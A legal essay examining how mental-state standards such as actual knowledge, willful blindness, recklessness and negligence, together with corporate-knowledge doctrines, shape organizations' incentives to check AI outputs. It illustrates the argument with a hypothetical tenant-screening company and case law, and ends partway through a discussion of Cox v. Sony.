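# How legal knowledge standards shape organizations' incentives to verify AI outputs

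## Mental states in law and what it means to verify an AI output

Legal liability often depends on what the defendant knew, suspected or avoided learning. A rule with this feature is called a knowledge standard. Someone who makes a false statement to a government agency or publishes a damaging falsehood about a politician may face heavy liability if they knew it was false and none if they honestly believed it. Lawyers call the required guilty state of mind scienter or, in criminal law, mens rea. Knowledge standards govern fraud, defamation of public figures, most serious crimes and false claims for public money.

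Organizations now give AI systems much of the writing and deciding that these rules cover. A deployer, meaning an organization that uses an AI system in its own work, can send out thousands of documents that none of its employees has read. A developer, which builds or trains the system, is even further removed from those documents. When one of them is false, there may be no human author who believed or disbelieved it. The state of mind that a law requires strongly affects whether the organization does better by checking the system's output or by leaving it unread.

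### The ladder of fault

American lawyers usually take their definitions of mental states from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute, a private law-reform body, produced in 1962 for legislatures to copy. Standard terms were badly needed. *Mens Rea*, a survey for the US Congress (Foster, 2021), reports that a federal commission once found 78 different mental-state terms in the main federal criminal title alone. The Code uses five levels, counting strict liability. Many states adopted them, but Congress never did, so the same word can still mean different things in different federal statutes.

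Purpose is the highest level. Under section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a person acts purposely toward a result when causing it is his "conscious object". In *Borden v. United States* (2021), four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a man who drives his car straight at a neighbor he hates, wanting to hit him.

A person can act knowingly without wanting the result. The getaway driver in the same opinion would prefer a clear road, but he sees a pedestrian in his path and drives on, knowing what will happen. The Code requires awareness that a result is practically certain or that a circumstance exists. The falsity of a statement is normally a circumstance. Actual knowledge is therefore awareness that a particular fact is true.

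Just below knowledge is willful blindness, which some courts and statutes call deliberate ignorance or conscious avoidance. An example is a man who is paid to drive a stranger's car across a border, feels nearly sure that there are drugs in the trunk, and deliberately avoids opening it. The Code has no separate category for willful blindness. Under section 2.02(7), awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case whose key passages Rantanen (2011) quotes, the Supreme Court required that the defendant both believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The difference could matter a lot to a company that strongly suspected a problem but never checked. The Code's wording would cover the company, while a court applying *Global-Tech*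 would have to find some act of avoidance.

A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting in *Borden*, described a driver who goes through a neighborhood at 80 miles an hour and runs over a child. The driver doesn't want or expect to hit anyone, but he knows the danger and accepts it. The Code requires that awareness, but some other laws use a more objective version of reckless disregard, under which a sufficiently obvious risk is enough even if the defendant never noticed it.

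A negligent person is unaware of a risk they should have noticed. For example, a driver who is chatting with her passenger and rolls through a stop sign she never saw is at fault because she should have seen it. Because the Code is a criminal code, it requires a gross deviation from reasonable care. In ordinary civil suits, a failure to take reasonable care is enough.

Strict liability needs no fault at all. A driver whose speedometer reads low gets the speeding ticket anyway.

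Proof of a more culpable mental state satisfies a requirement for any less culpable one, so a defendant cannot defeat a recklessness charge by showing that they acted knowingly. Critics whom Foster cites complain that the line between knowing a circumstance and being reckless about it comes down to "high probability" against "substantial risk", and the Code defines neither numerically. For an organization deciding whether to check its AI system, the line between recklessness in the Code's sense and negligence matters more. A defendant who was truly unaware of the risk has a defense when the law requires recklessness or a more culpable state, but under a negligence standard that lack of awareness may itself be the fault.

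### A statute that joins three rungs

A legislature can cover several mental states with one term. The False Claims Act, the US statute that penalizes knowingly submitting false claims for government money, defines "knowingly" to include three. Under the U.S. Code (2020), a person acts knowingly if they have actual knowledge of the information, or if they act in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of its truth or falsity. The government needs "no proof of specific intent to defraud". This definition is much broader than the everyday meaning of "knowingly", but it doesn't include negligence.

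A violator owes three times the government's loss, plus a fine for each violation. A court may reduce the multiple to two if the violator cooperates fully and discloses everything it knows within 30 days of first obtaining the information, provided that no proceedings have begun and it does not know of an investigation. A company that finds a false claim in its own files therefore has some reason to report it quickly, though even the reduced penalty is large.

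The leading interpretation of the definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023). Pharmacies had reported their full retail prices to government health programs as their "usual and customary" charges while offering many customers discounts. A lower court ruled for the pharmacies because a reasonable person could have read the phrase as they did. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning, holding that whether a defendant acted knowingly depends on what it thought when it submitted the claim. A company that believed its claims were false therefore can't defend itself with a reading that someone else might honestly have adopted.

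The Court also explained the two lower forms of knowledge. Deliberate ignorance means being aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoiding steps that would confirm it. Reckless disregard means being conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false and submitting it anyway. A "substantial risk" is easier to prove than the "high probability" required by *Global-Tech*, so deliberate ignorance under this statute seems to be a somewhat wider category than willful blindness in patent law. The labels for these standards are a poor guide to their meaning, since another part of the U.S. Code gives the same three-part definition to "knows or has reason to know", a phrase that sounds like negligence to an ordinary reader.

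### Whose state of mind counts

None of these definitions obviously applies to software. A language model can produce a false accusation, but the law does not recognize it as a person with intentions of its own, and fining it would be pointless. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practicing lawyers, describes the resulting gap in criminal law, where there are real victims and damage but no obvious person to punish. Prosecutors therefore look to the people around the system. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, they found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming service.

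Some defendants have tried to blame the AI system itself. Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, was a separate entity. In 2024 the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its site. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the customer did not have to prove that anyone at the airline knew the answer was wrong. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code now bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants can still make other arguments, including about causation and foreseeability, and plaintiffs must still prove a guilty state of mind where a claim requires one.

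A plaintiff in that position has to look for the state of mind inside the company. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) sets out the three independent grounds on which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown fault, and he had not shown damages. On fault, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (Loeb & Loeb, 2025) explains that a public figure had to prove that OpenAI knew the statements were false or was aware that it was likely circulating false information. The test therefore concerned the company's awareness, not what ChatGPT "knew". Walters also failed to show ordinary negligence. *ChatGPT Defeats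 Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's refusal to call a publisher negligent merely because it knows that it can make mistakes. Establishing what a company knows is a separate difficulty, because a company has no single mind.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that if liability depends on intention and software has none, people could escape liability by handing tasks to software. They propose that courts use two old techniques instead of searching for an actual intention. Courts can ascribe an intention, as tort law does when it treats someone who was substantially certain of causing harm as having desired it. Or they can measure conduct against an external standard, usually what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking.

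Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human actor, they would also require the people who design, maintain and implement the program to use reasonable care instead. Rules already at least as strict as negligence would stay the same. They argue that, in general, nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one.

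Ayres and Balkin argue against subjective standards for AI programs because they think the best reason for such standards is to protect liberty. A public figure suing for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard for the truth, because an easier standard to meet would frighten people out of public debate. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about online threats in *Counterman v. Colorado*, while admitting that its rule would shield some speech the state could otherwise punish. A program has no liberty to lose and can't be frightened, so this reasoning doesn't apply to it. Listeners have a right to receive information, but Ayres and Balkin reply that this interest has never protected a human speaker who defames with actual malice, so it can't justify a subjective test for a program.

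This argument is persuasive for text that a program delivers straight to the public, but less so for text that a person chooses to publish. Fear of a lawsuit can still silence newspaper editors who use AI to draft stories. Ayres and Balkin partly accept this point. For a person who prompts a model and publishes the result, they would keep the ordinary rules of defamation but add a duty to take reasonable steps to verify the content. In a story about a public figure, adding this duty looks much like replacing the actual malice standard with negligence.

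A December 2023 Senate bill on AI in finance took a similar approach. According to Ayres and Balkin, it would have dropped the scienter requirement for securities violations and imposed strict liability, except on those who took reasonable steps to prevent the violation. Under rules of this type, a company cannot defend itself by claiming ignorance that a reasonable company would have cured. But a plaintiff can still recover nothing under an objective standard, as *Walters* shows, and for now knowledge standards remain in force across large areas of law.

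### Checking, sampling and testing

A duty to take reasonable steps leaves open which steps, and an invented company makes the choices easier to see. It screens tenants. Landlords pay for a report on each applicant, an AI system writes the reports from court filings and rental records, and the company sells 100,000 of them a year. Two percent, or 2,000 reports, are wrong in a way that damages the applicant. One attributes to her an eviction that belongs to somebody with the same name; another describes a dismissed case as a judgment against the tenant. (A real American screening company would have to deal with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which has its own standards of fault. The invented one is useful for comparing different standards on the same facts.)

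Verification means a check that could show an AI output is wrong, made before anyone relies on the output or soon after. This definition excludes many of the reviews done in offices. An employee who approves several hundred reports an hour without access to the underlying records is doing a nominal review, which is a human sign-off that could not realistically detect or change a wrong output.

The most thorough method is to check each output. A person or a second program opens the court file behind every reported eviction and compares the names and dates of birth. Only this method can find all 2,000 bad reports, but it also eliminates most of the savings from automation.

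Sampling is far cheaper. If the company properly checks 500 reports chosen at random, it should expect to find about ten with errors, from which it could infer an error rate between 1% and 3.6%. Even 150 reports would give it a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. But the larger sample would identify only about ten of the applicants the company has wronged. Roughly 1,990 others would remain unidentified, although the company would know that such applicants probably exist.

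To test the system before use, the company runs it on past applicants whose histories it has already established and counts the mistakes. This forecasts the error rate and may expose a pattern, such as frequent mistakes about applicants with common surnames. The test does not show whether any particular report the company later sells is accurate, and the forecast becomes unreliable if the records or the model change.

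Ayres and Balkin similarly divide the work between designers and users. Designers should test thoroughly, filter out harmful material and keep updating their systems, while users should take reasonable steps to verify what they publish. Ayres and Balkin accept that some future models may err so rarely that users can reasonably rely on them, but in 2024 they thought such reliance unwarranted. Under this scheme, a screening company that buys its model from a developer is a user, and the developer's good test results would not by themselves discharge the company's duty.

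Under a knowledge standard, the important difference between the three methods is what the company knows afterwards. A test or a sample gives it an error rate, and a sample also identifies a few of the applicants with false reports. Checking every report identifies all of them, and if the company then sells a report it has found to be false, it acts with actual knowledge, which is near the top of the ladder. If it never opens a court file, the same 2,000 applicants suffer the same harm, but nobody at the company can identify a particular false report. This raises the question of whether the company is safer if it never checks, leaving aside the cost of checking.

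## How an organization can know something when people and software share the work

Whether the screening company gains anything by not checking the court files depends partly on whose knowledge counts as the company's. Courts have three main ways of attributing particular people's knowledge to a company, all of which predate the software that now writes the reports.

### Adding up what employees know

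The usual American rule is respondeat superior, under which an employer is legally responsible for what its employees do in the course of their work. Under this rule, a company knows a fact if any one employee learned it on the job. If an analyst at the screening company notices that a report lists someone else's eviction under an applicant's name, the company knows the report is false, even if the analyst is junior and tells nobody.

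English law has traditionally been much more lenient toward companies. Under its directing-mind rule, a company knows only what the people who control it know. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a supermarket charged a customer full price for washing powder it had advertised at a discount. The store manager should have caught the mistake, but the House of Lords held that he was too junior to count as the company's mind. Parliament has since extended corporate liability for economic crimes to the acts of senior managers, but that still wouldn't cover the analyst. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Toward More Efficient Corporate Knowledge* (2018) calls this kind of test the most restrictive, because it considers only high-ranking personnel.

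Diamantis (2019) points out in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* that respondeat superior requires prosecutors to find one employee who knew everything needed for a conviction, which lets a company divide information among employees so that none of them knows enough. The collective knowledge doctrine avoids this problem by adding together what all the employees know.

Its best-known application is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than that by handing a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank did not report the withdrawals until it received a grand jury subpoena. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and others knew the remaining parts, the bank knew the whole rule. The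 jury convicted the bank. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies routinely divide up knowledge.

The verdict may not have depended on the doctrine. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". That would have been enough under respondeat superior. But both head tellers were acquitted of aiding the bank's failure to file, so the jury may have relied on employees' combined knowledge. The jury could not establish the bank's willfulness by combining what several employees innocently knew. It needed either an employee who willfully failed to file or "flagrant organizational indifference" to the rules.

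In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (SAIC), the D.C. Circuit (2010) refused to use collective knowledge under the False Claims Act. SAIC had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material and promised that it had no conflicts of interest, while also working with businesses that had a stake in that recycling. The trial judge had told the jury that it could combine everything the employees knew and ask whether this gave a reasonably complete picture of a false claim. The jury had found against SAIC, and the damages and penalties came to about $6.5 million.

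The D.C. Circuit threw out the False Claims Act verdict because of the jury instruction. The instruction allowed jurors to find that SAIC "knew" its claims were false even if no employee knew of both sets of contracts and the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. That would impose liability for negligence, which the Act excludes. The court upheld the verdict for breach of contract.

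The court added, however, that if a contractor's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, a plaintiff may be able to use that structure to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. Congress had aimed those terms at executives who insulate themselves from what their subordinates are doing. A company that separates its departments so that nobody will notice a problem is therefore at risk in either court.

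The courts differ over cases in which employees fail to share information by honest mistake. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, published by the University of Chicago Law Review, gives the example of an employee at a tax preparer who unknowingly submits a return containing false information. Under a broad collective knowledge doctrine, the employer could be guilty of a crime because one part of the business failed to communicate with another. At the screening company, one engineer might know that a county's records omit dates of birth, while another knows that the system then matches people by name alone. The First Circuit's instruction would let a jury combine the two facts. The D.C. Circuit would ask why the engineers didn't share what they knew, which seems the better question if the law is supposed to punish something worse than carelessness.

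### When the fact was never in anyone's head

Even the collective knowledge doctrine combines only what people know. If the screening system matched an applicant to a stranger's eviction and no employee saw the match, the doctrine gives no basis for saying the organization knew about it.

Diamantis argues that this gap will grow as companies automate. His summary on Oxford Law Blogs gives the example of a bank's algorithm that trades on inside information. If an employee made the same trades, the bank could be liable. But an algorithm is not an employee and has no mental state, so respondeat superior has nothing to attribute to the bank. Diamantis expects companies to respond by automating before they have tested their systems properly.

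The gap is widest for offenses that require purpose or actual knowledge. If an employee designed the algorithm to break the law, the ordinary rule still works. It also works for many careless or reckless designs, provided the law in question requires no more than negligence or recklessness. Because software is cheaper than staff, it would be hard to tell how much of the rush to automate comes from a wish to avoid liability.

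In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis (2020) proposes closing the gap with the extended mind thesis from philosophy, which holds that a person's mind can include outside aids that do enough of the person's thinking. The standard example is a notebook that someone relies on in place of memory. Diamantis argues by analogy that the law should sometimes treat companies as knowing the information stored on their servers and intending the decisions that their automated systems reach. The aim is for a company to have the same legal state of mind whether its software or its employees behave in a certain way.

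A server holds far more information than anyone could use, and having information is not the same as knowing what it implies. Diamantis makes this point in his own earlier work, where he asks readers to imagine receiving $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96, and then asks whether they have five dollars. Most people have all the information they need but don't know the answer until they add the amounts, which total $4.94. If everything on a server counted as knowledge, a large company would know almost everything about itself, and a knowledge requirement would do little to separate the guilty from the innocent.

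Parity is the more promising part of the proposal, but it is less severe than it sounds. A human clerk who attributes an eviction to the wrong Maria Lopez has usually made a mistake, so the same behavior by software should also count as a mistake. It would start to look like knowledge only if the company kept making the error after something that would have alerted a human clerk.

*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) instead proposes that the law treat an algorithm as a company's employee for the purposes of liability if the company exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. Plaintiffs could then use the existing rules about employees. This fits how courts already treat what software does. The Canadian tribunal did not let Air Canada disclaim responsibility for its chatbot, and a court has since ruled that the government could not blame ChatGPT.

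Treating software's conduct as the company's is easier than establishing what the software knew. Respondeat superior attributes an employee's knowledge to the employer, but according to Diamantis, an algorithm has no knowledge to attribute. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis 2021) uses control and benefit to explain when an algorithm's conduct is the company's act. For the mental state, it refers back to the extended mind article, and a court would infer that state from patterns of harmful conduct. The proposal to treat algorithms like employees therefore has to be combined with the extended mind proposal whenever a law requires knowledge.

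The control requirement also creates an awkward incentive for companies to give up control. A screening company that rents a model and leaves all the settings to the developer could argue that it doesn't control the algorithm enough to employ it. Diamantis doesn't regard the general problem as solved. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), he concludes that most of the available models of vicarious liability fail his criteria.

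### The programmer's knowledge and the company's systems

Courts outside the United States have dealt with related problems without treating the software as having a mind.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court looked to a programmer's knowledge to decide what a company knew. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by algorithm. After a fault at the exchange, B2C2's program fell back on a preset price and sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. One of Quoine's defenses was mistake, which depended on whether B2C2 knew that the buyers were mistaken about the price. No human at B2C2 was thinking about the trades when they took place, so the majority asked what the programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until the trades, and whether he had meant to exploit a mistake. He had chosen the fallback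 price to protect B2C2 when market data ran out, so the defense failed. The one dissenting judge would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades.

The majority's rule worked because the program was deterministic, meaning it always followed the programmer's instructions in the same way when given the same inputs. A language model that writes tenant reports is different, because its developers never considered Maria Lopez or her county's records, and they work for a different company from the one selling the report. If the screening company is treated as knowing only what those developers knew, it will usually know nothing relevant to the report.

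Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using the way an AI system operates as evidence of human fault. A system's pursuit of a goal would be evidence about intent, its predictions about foresight, and its safety features about whether people took enough care. A court could then trace responsibility among the developer, the deployer and the user. This avoids the difficulty with the employed algorithm, since the guilty mind always belongs to a human or to a company that acts through humans. But it can't create a guilty mind if every human involved was innocent.

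The scholar Elise Bant proposed a theory called systems intentionality, which Australian lawyers have developed. It finds a company's state of mind in the systems and practices the company adopts and keeps using. The theory received support in the High Court of Australia in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), which did not involve AI. A college whose students paid with government loans knew that recruiters might sign up people who were unsuitable or didn't understand what they were agreeing to. It had two safeguards, a call to check on new students and a procedure for withdrawing those who never took part, but it removed both to increase its revenue. The Court upheld the finding that the college had acted unconscionably.

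This approach suits automated work quite well, because a system's design and history can be examined even if no one was watching it run. If the screening company used to compare dates of birth and dropped the comparison to save money, that choice is strong evidence of what it was prepared to accept. The case is a limited precedent, though, because senior people at the college understood the risks. The court didn't have to decide whether an organization can know something through a system that surprised everyone. A matching error that nobody designed or noticed may show only that the system was bad.

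### Putting a number on corporate knowledge

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to make the extended corporate mind measurable. The basic unit is a pipeline, which is any procedure a company has for establishing a fact. At the screening company, this might be a program that retrieves the court file, has a model summarize it and then checks the summary. Each pipeline gets a score:

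score = 1/(1 + T/τ) × (1 − total error)

Here T is the time or cost of running the pipeline, and τ is a reference time that depends on the context. The total error combines the chances of error in retrieval, generation and verification, assuming these errors are independent. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available pipeline. If that score reaches a threshold, which depends on the stakes and the legal standard, the company has the capacity to know the fact.

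Suppose the pipeline takes a tenth of the reference time and its three stages have error rates of 2%, 5% and 1%. The first factor is then 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The chance that all three stages are correct is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.92. Multiplying the two gives a score of about 0.84, well above the threshold of 0.7 used in Perrier's simulations.

Perrier then connects the scores to the legal standards. Under this approach, a company has actual knowledge if it ran a sufficiently good pipeline. It has constructive knowledge, meaning that it ought to have known, if it had such a pipeline but didn't run it. Refusing to run an accurate pipeline that takes few resources would also be evidence of willful blindness. This approach is appealing because a company could no longer plead ignorance of something it could have looked up in seconds.

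But a high score does not mean that the pipeline's answer about a particular report is probably right. Suppose the screening company runs this pipeline on all 100,000 reports, and it errs on about 7.8% of good and bad reports alike. It would correctly flag about 1,840 of the 2,000 bad reports, but it would also flag about 7,670 good ones. Only around one in five flagged reports would be false, so it would be strange to say that the company knows each flagged report is false.

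The formula also treats speed oddly. Perrier simulated two companies searching a set of 62 documents. "LegacyCorp" used a slow keyword search, and "ModernCorp" used a faster search by meaning, with a language model to check the results. In two of the four tasks, LegacyCorp found everything it needed without error, but it took about six seconds instead of two. It scored about 0.63, against ModernCorp's 0.83, and fell below the threshold for knowledge. A court would be unlikely to accept that a company did not know about an incriminating memo because its general counsel took six seconds to find it. The simulation is very simplified, and a court could choose a longer reference time, but the formula would still impose some cutoff of this kind.

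LegacyCorp scored zero in the other two tasks because its keyword search missed the damaging documents, which used euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price fixing. This raises a more serious worry for a rule meant to discourage ignorance, because if the score depends on the tools a company has, the company can keep its score low by not building any. Perrier's own mathematics implies this, since adding a better tool never lowers the score.

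Perrier discusses a case of this type, in which a bank keeps an outdated system for detecting money laundering although its competitors have adopted much better ones. The bank has the data and staff to build a better system but wants to save money. Perrier says a regulator could argue that the bank had constructive knowledge, because the better pipeline was within reach. That result is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the formula, which counts only pipelines within the company's own stack and would also have to count tools the company should have built.

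Testing less can also help a company avoid being found to know something. Perrier recommends that courts add a margin to each measured error rate to account for the limited size of the test. If the screening company tested each stage of its pipeline on 10,000 cases and measured the same error rates as before, one of Perrier's suggested formulas would add about 1.2 percentage points to each rate, and the score would be about 0.81. If it tested each stage on only 100 cases, the margin would be about 12 points, the score would fall to 0.56, and the company would no longer count as knowing. Perrier does say that using a high-stakes system with no validation at all would be evidence of recklessness, which removes some of the benefit of testing less, but this wouldn't deter a company from running only a small test.

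Diamantis's 2019 article offers a better way to handle missing tools. It would make a company's knowledge depend on how much effort it would take to manage the information and how obvious the fact would be to similar companies. NYU's *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* applies the same idea to information systems, considering how much it would have cost to build one that brought the scattered facts together and how common such systems are among the company's peers. Under this test, the bank could not avoid a finding of knowledge by keeping its old software. An entire industry might avoid one if none of its members built the better system, although the cost factor should count against them as tools become cheaper.

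The drawback of this repair is that "knowledge" starts to mean what a reasonable company would have found out. That is close to negligence, and the D.C. Circuit rejected collective knowledge under the False Claims Act because it allowed liability for negligence. A legislature could adopt such a test openly, but a court would have a harder time justifying it under a statute that requires actual knowledge.

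### Unread logs and a model's own warnings

Suppose the screening system logs each eviction it matches by name alone, and nobody opens the log. Does the company know about those matches?

Under the three traditional rules, the company doesn't know what the log says, because no employee has read it and so there is no knowledge to attribute or combine. The extended corporate mind theory suggests that the company does know, since the information is on its servers. Perrier's answer would depend on how quickly and reliably the company could search the log. If the log is a simple text file, the company probably ought to have known.

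Diamantis has more recently used a much narrower idea of knowledge. In *Information About Data* (2026), Diamantis, Sun and Nithyanand proposed that a company knows how it handles personal data only if somebody has described its practices in a form people can understand and the description has reached the relevant parts of the business, such as the lawyers and senior executives. An unread log fails this test. They set aside the legal definition because they were interested in whether a company knows enough about itself to change its behavior when the law threatens it. They concluded from interviews and surveys of employees that companies are most likely to understand their own data practices when they have strong documentation and oversight and their departments talk to each other. They propose requiring detailed disclosures, signed by people from the relevant departments, so that the company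 has to learn the facts to fill in the form.

This seems more useful than declaring that the company already knew what was in the log. If every stored line counted as knowledge, the easiest way for a company to limit what it legally knew would be to stop keeping logs, and investigators would lose the evidence as well.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning suggests that, under the False Claims Act, an unread log entry is not itself knowledge, but the reason nobody read it may show deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. A manager's instruction to switch off the alerts would be strong evidence. The evidence would be much weaker if the entry was one of millions that the software produced by default and no one had realized what it meant.

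Whether the company knows about a warning from the model depends largely on where the warning appears. If the system prints "date of birth missing, match uncertain" on the screen of the employee who approves the report, the employee has seen it and the company knows about it under respondeat superior. If the warning goes only to another program, it is legally much like the log. Under Mukherjee and Chang's approach, it could still be useful evidence, because someone who builds a warning for uncertain matches presumably expected some to occur. The warning's content also matters. A note about one applicant's missing date of birth gives the employee a reason to open that applicant's court file, while a line at the bottom of every report saying that AI can make mistakes gives no reason to open one file rather than another.

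## Knowing that a tool makes errors and knowing which outputs are wrong

The screening company's managers presumably believe the warning at the bottom of every report that AI can make mistakes, so they know that some of their reports are false. But they don't know that Maria Lopez's report is false, and most laws that require actual knowledge require knowledge about the particular report.

A person has actual knowledge of a fact only if they are aware of it at the relevant time, which is usually when they make the statement or decision. They don't have to be certain. In *Intel v. Sulyma* (2020), a retirement plan had given a worker documents about its investments, and he said he couldn't remember reading them. The Supreme Court unanimously held that he had "actual knowledge" only if he had actually become aware of the information, though a court could infer awareness from circumstantial evidence.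 Sulyma was the plaintiff, so the Court didn't decide what a defendant company knows. But under the same ordinary meaning, a company that has a false report on its server and hasn't read it seems to lack actual knowledge of the error.

### What an audit of 500 reports establishes

Suppose the company audits a random sample of 500 of last year's reports and finds ten errors, as expected. From this sample, it can estimate that about 2,000 reports a year are wrong, with a 95% interval from roughly 1,100 to 3,600. Even at the low end, the company has wronged more than a thousand applicants, but it can identify only the ten whose reports were in the sample.

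Each of the 99,500 unexamined reports is still about 98% likely to be right. A manager can sincerely believe each one while being practically certain that some are false. If a law requires knowledge that a particular report was false, the audit provides that knowledge for only ten reports.

Even for those ten reports, the audit does not turn last year's sales into knowing falsehoods. In *Supervalu*, the Supreme Court looked at what the defendant thought when it submitted its claims, and most knowledge standards similarly concern what a defendant knew when it acted. But if the company sells one of the ten again without correcting it, it acts with actual knowledge. Laws differ on whether it must also correct the copies that landlords already have. American tort law recognizes a limited duty to correct an honest statement that later turns out to be false, mainly while the other party is still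 deciding whether to complete a deal. The company would be unwise to rely on the limits of that duty, since correcting ten reports and writing to the landlords who bought them costs very little.

A rule that requires actual knowledge of a particular falsehood does not make the company do anything about the other 1,990 or so bad reports. The company still knows the error rate, which is evidence of risk under recklessness and negligence standards. That knowledge can also make a different statement knowingly false. If the company advertises that 99.9% of its reports are accurate, it knows after the audit that the advertisement is wrong, although it still can't identify most of the bad reports.

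### Why statistical knowledge usually isn't enough

The legal scholar Kenneth Simons examined this distinction in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). Someone has statistical knowledge when they are nearly certain that an activity will cause harm if they carry it out on a large enough scale, although any single instance probably won't. For example, a builder who takes on a huge construction project may be nearly certain that a worker will die. The law does not treat the builder as having knowingly killed anyone, and it may find no fault if the safety precautions were reasonable. It treats a person much more harshly if they know that one particular act will almost certainly injure somebody. Simons largely defends this difference in treatment.

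The American Law Institute's current restatement of tort law has a similar limit. A defendant who is substantially certain that their actions will cause harm normally counts as intending it, but the restatement would apply this rule only when the harm is to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group in one place. The defendant doesn't need to know the victim's name. A man who bombs a crowded train knows that he will kill people, even if he has never met any of the passengers.

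One reason for the distinction is that statistical knowledge depends heavily on the size of the business. At a 2% error rate, a firm that sells ten reports a year has about an 18% chance of selling at least one bad report, while the large screening company is virtually certain to sell many. Yet each applicant faces the same risk from either firm, and the small firm may have been no more careful. If near-certainty of some harm were enough for knowledge, the large company would be guilty of something much worse only because it had more customers.

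Railways, hospitals and vaccine makers know that they will hurt some people, and most of us want them to continue. Under negligence and recklessness standards, a court can ask whether the risk was worth taking and what reducing it would have required. Knowledge standards usually give courts little room to consider those questions, which is reasonable when the defendant could have avoided the harm by not doing one particular thing.

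These arguments are good reasons to judge statistical knowledge under another standard. They are much less reassuring where a statute punishes only actual knowledge, because a company that knows it is harming 2,000 people, but not which ones, may owe nothing even though it would be liable if it knew of a single identified victim.

The distinction also becomes less clear when an audit finds a pattern in the errors. Suppose ten of the 500 sampled reports came from a county whose records omit dates of birth, and six of those ten were wrong. The county would account for about 2,000 reports a year, around 1,200 of them false, although with only ten reports sampled, the true error rate there could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The company still doesn't know that a particular report from this county is false, but it has good reason to suspect every one of them. Under the Model Penal Code, awareness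 of a "high probability" can count as knowledge, but the Code doesn't specify whether 60% is high enough.

The pattern also makes checking much cheaper. If it costs $4 to open a court file, checking all 99,500 unexamined reports would cost $398,000, or about $200 for each error found. Checking a year's reports from that one county would cost $8,000, or less than $7 per error. A company that knew this and still sold the reports unchecked would struggle to defend itself under any standard below actual knowledge.

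### Courts that require specific knowledge

Online marketplaces and video sites faced this problem long before language models existed. The jeweler Tiffany sued eBay over counterfeit silver that sellers listed on its site. Tiffany had bought supposed Tiffany pieces on eBay, inspected them, and concluded that about three-quarters were fake. The trial court criticized Tiffany's method but accepted that eBay knew it had a substantial counterfeiting problem.

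In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled for eBay on contributory trademark infringement, which means helping somebody else infringe. Tiffany had to show that eBay knew which listings were infringing, and general knowledge that many sellers were dishonest was not enough. eBay removed listings when Tiffany reported them. The court also warned that a company with reason to suspect infringement may not deliberately avoid learning about specific sales.

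If Tiffany's figure was right, any given listing was more likely to be fake than genuine, yet that did not amount to knowledge. This reasoning may protect the screening company less, because the company can check the court file. eBay never handled the jewelry and would have hurt honest sellers by removing every listing.

*Viacom v. YouTube* (2012) applied similar reasoning to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The Act protects websites from damages for what their users upload, but a site can lose this protection if it knows of infringing material, or of facts that make the infringement apparent, and does not promptly remove it. The Second Circuit held that both conditions refer to specific items, because a website can promptly remove a video only if it knows which one to remove. YouTube employees had estimated that 75% to 80% of streams contained copyrighted material, but this estimate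 did not settle the case. The appeals court sent the case back partly because a jury might infer from internal messages naming particular television shows that YouTube knew about specific clips. The trial judge then ruled for YouTube again.

These cases gave providers a fairly clear rule that they had to act once they learned about a specific infringement. But in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that even quite specific knowledge was not enough for contributory copyright liability. Cox provided internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for music companies sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to infringe copyrights. Cox terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said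 its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion before the case reached the Supreme Court.

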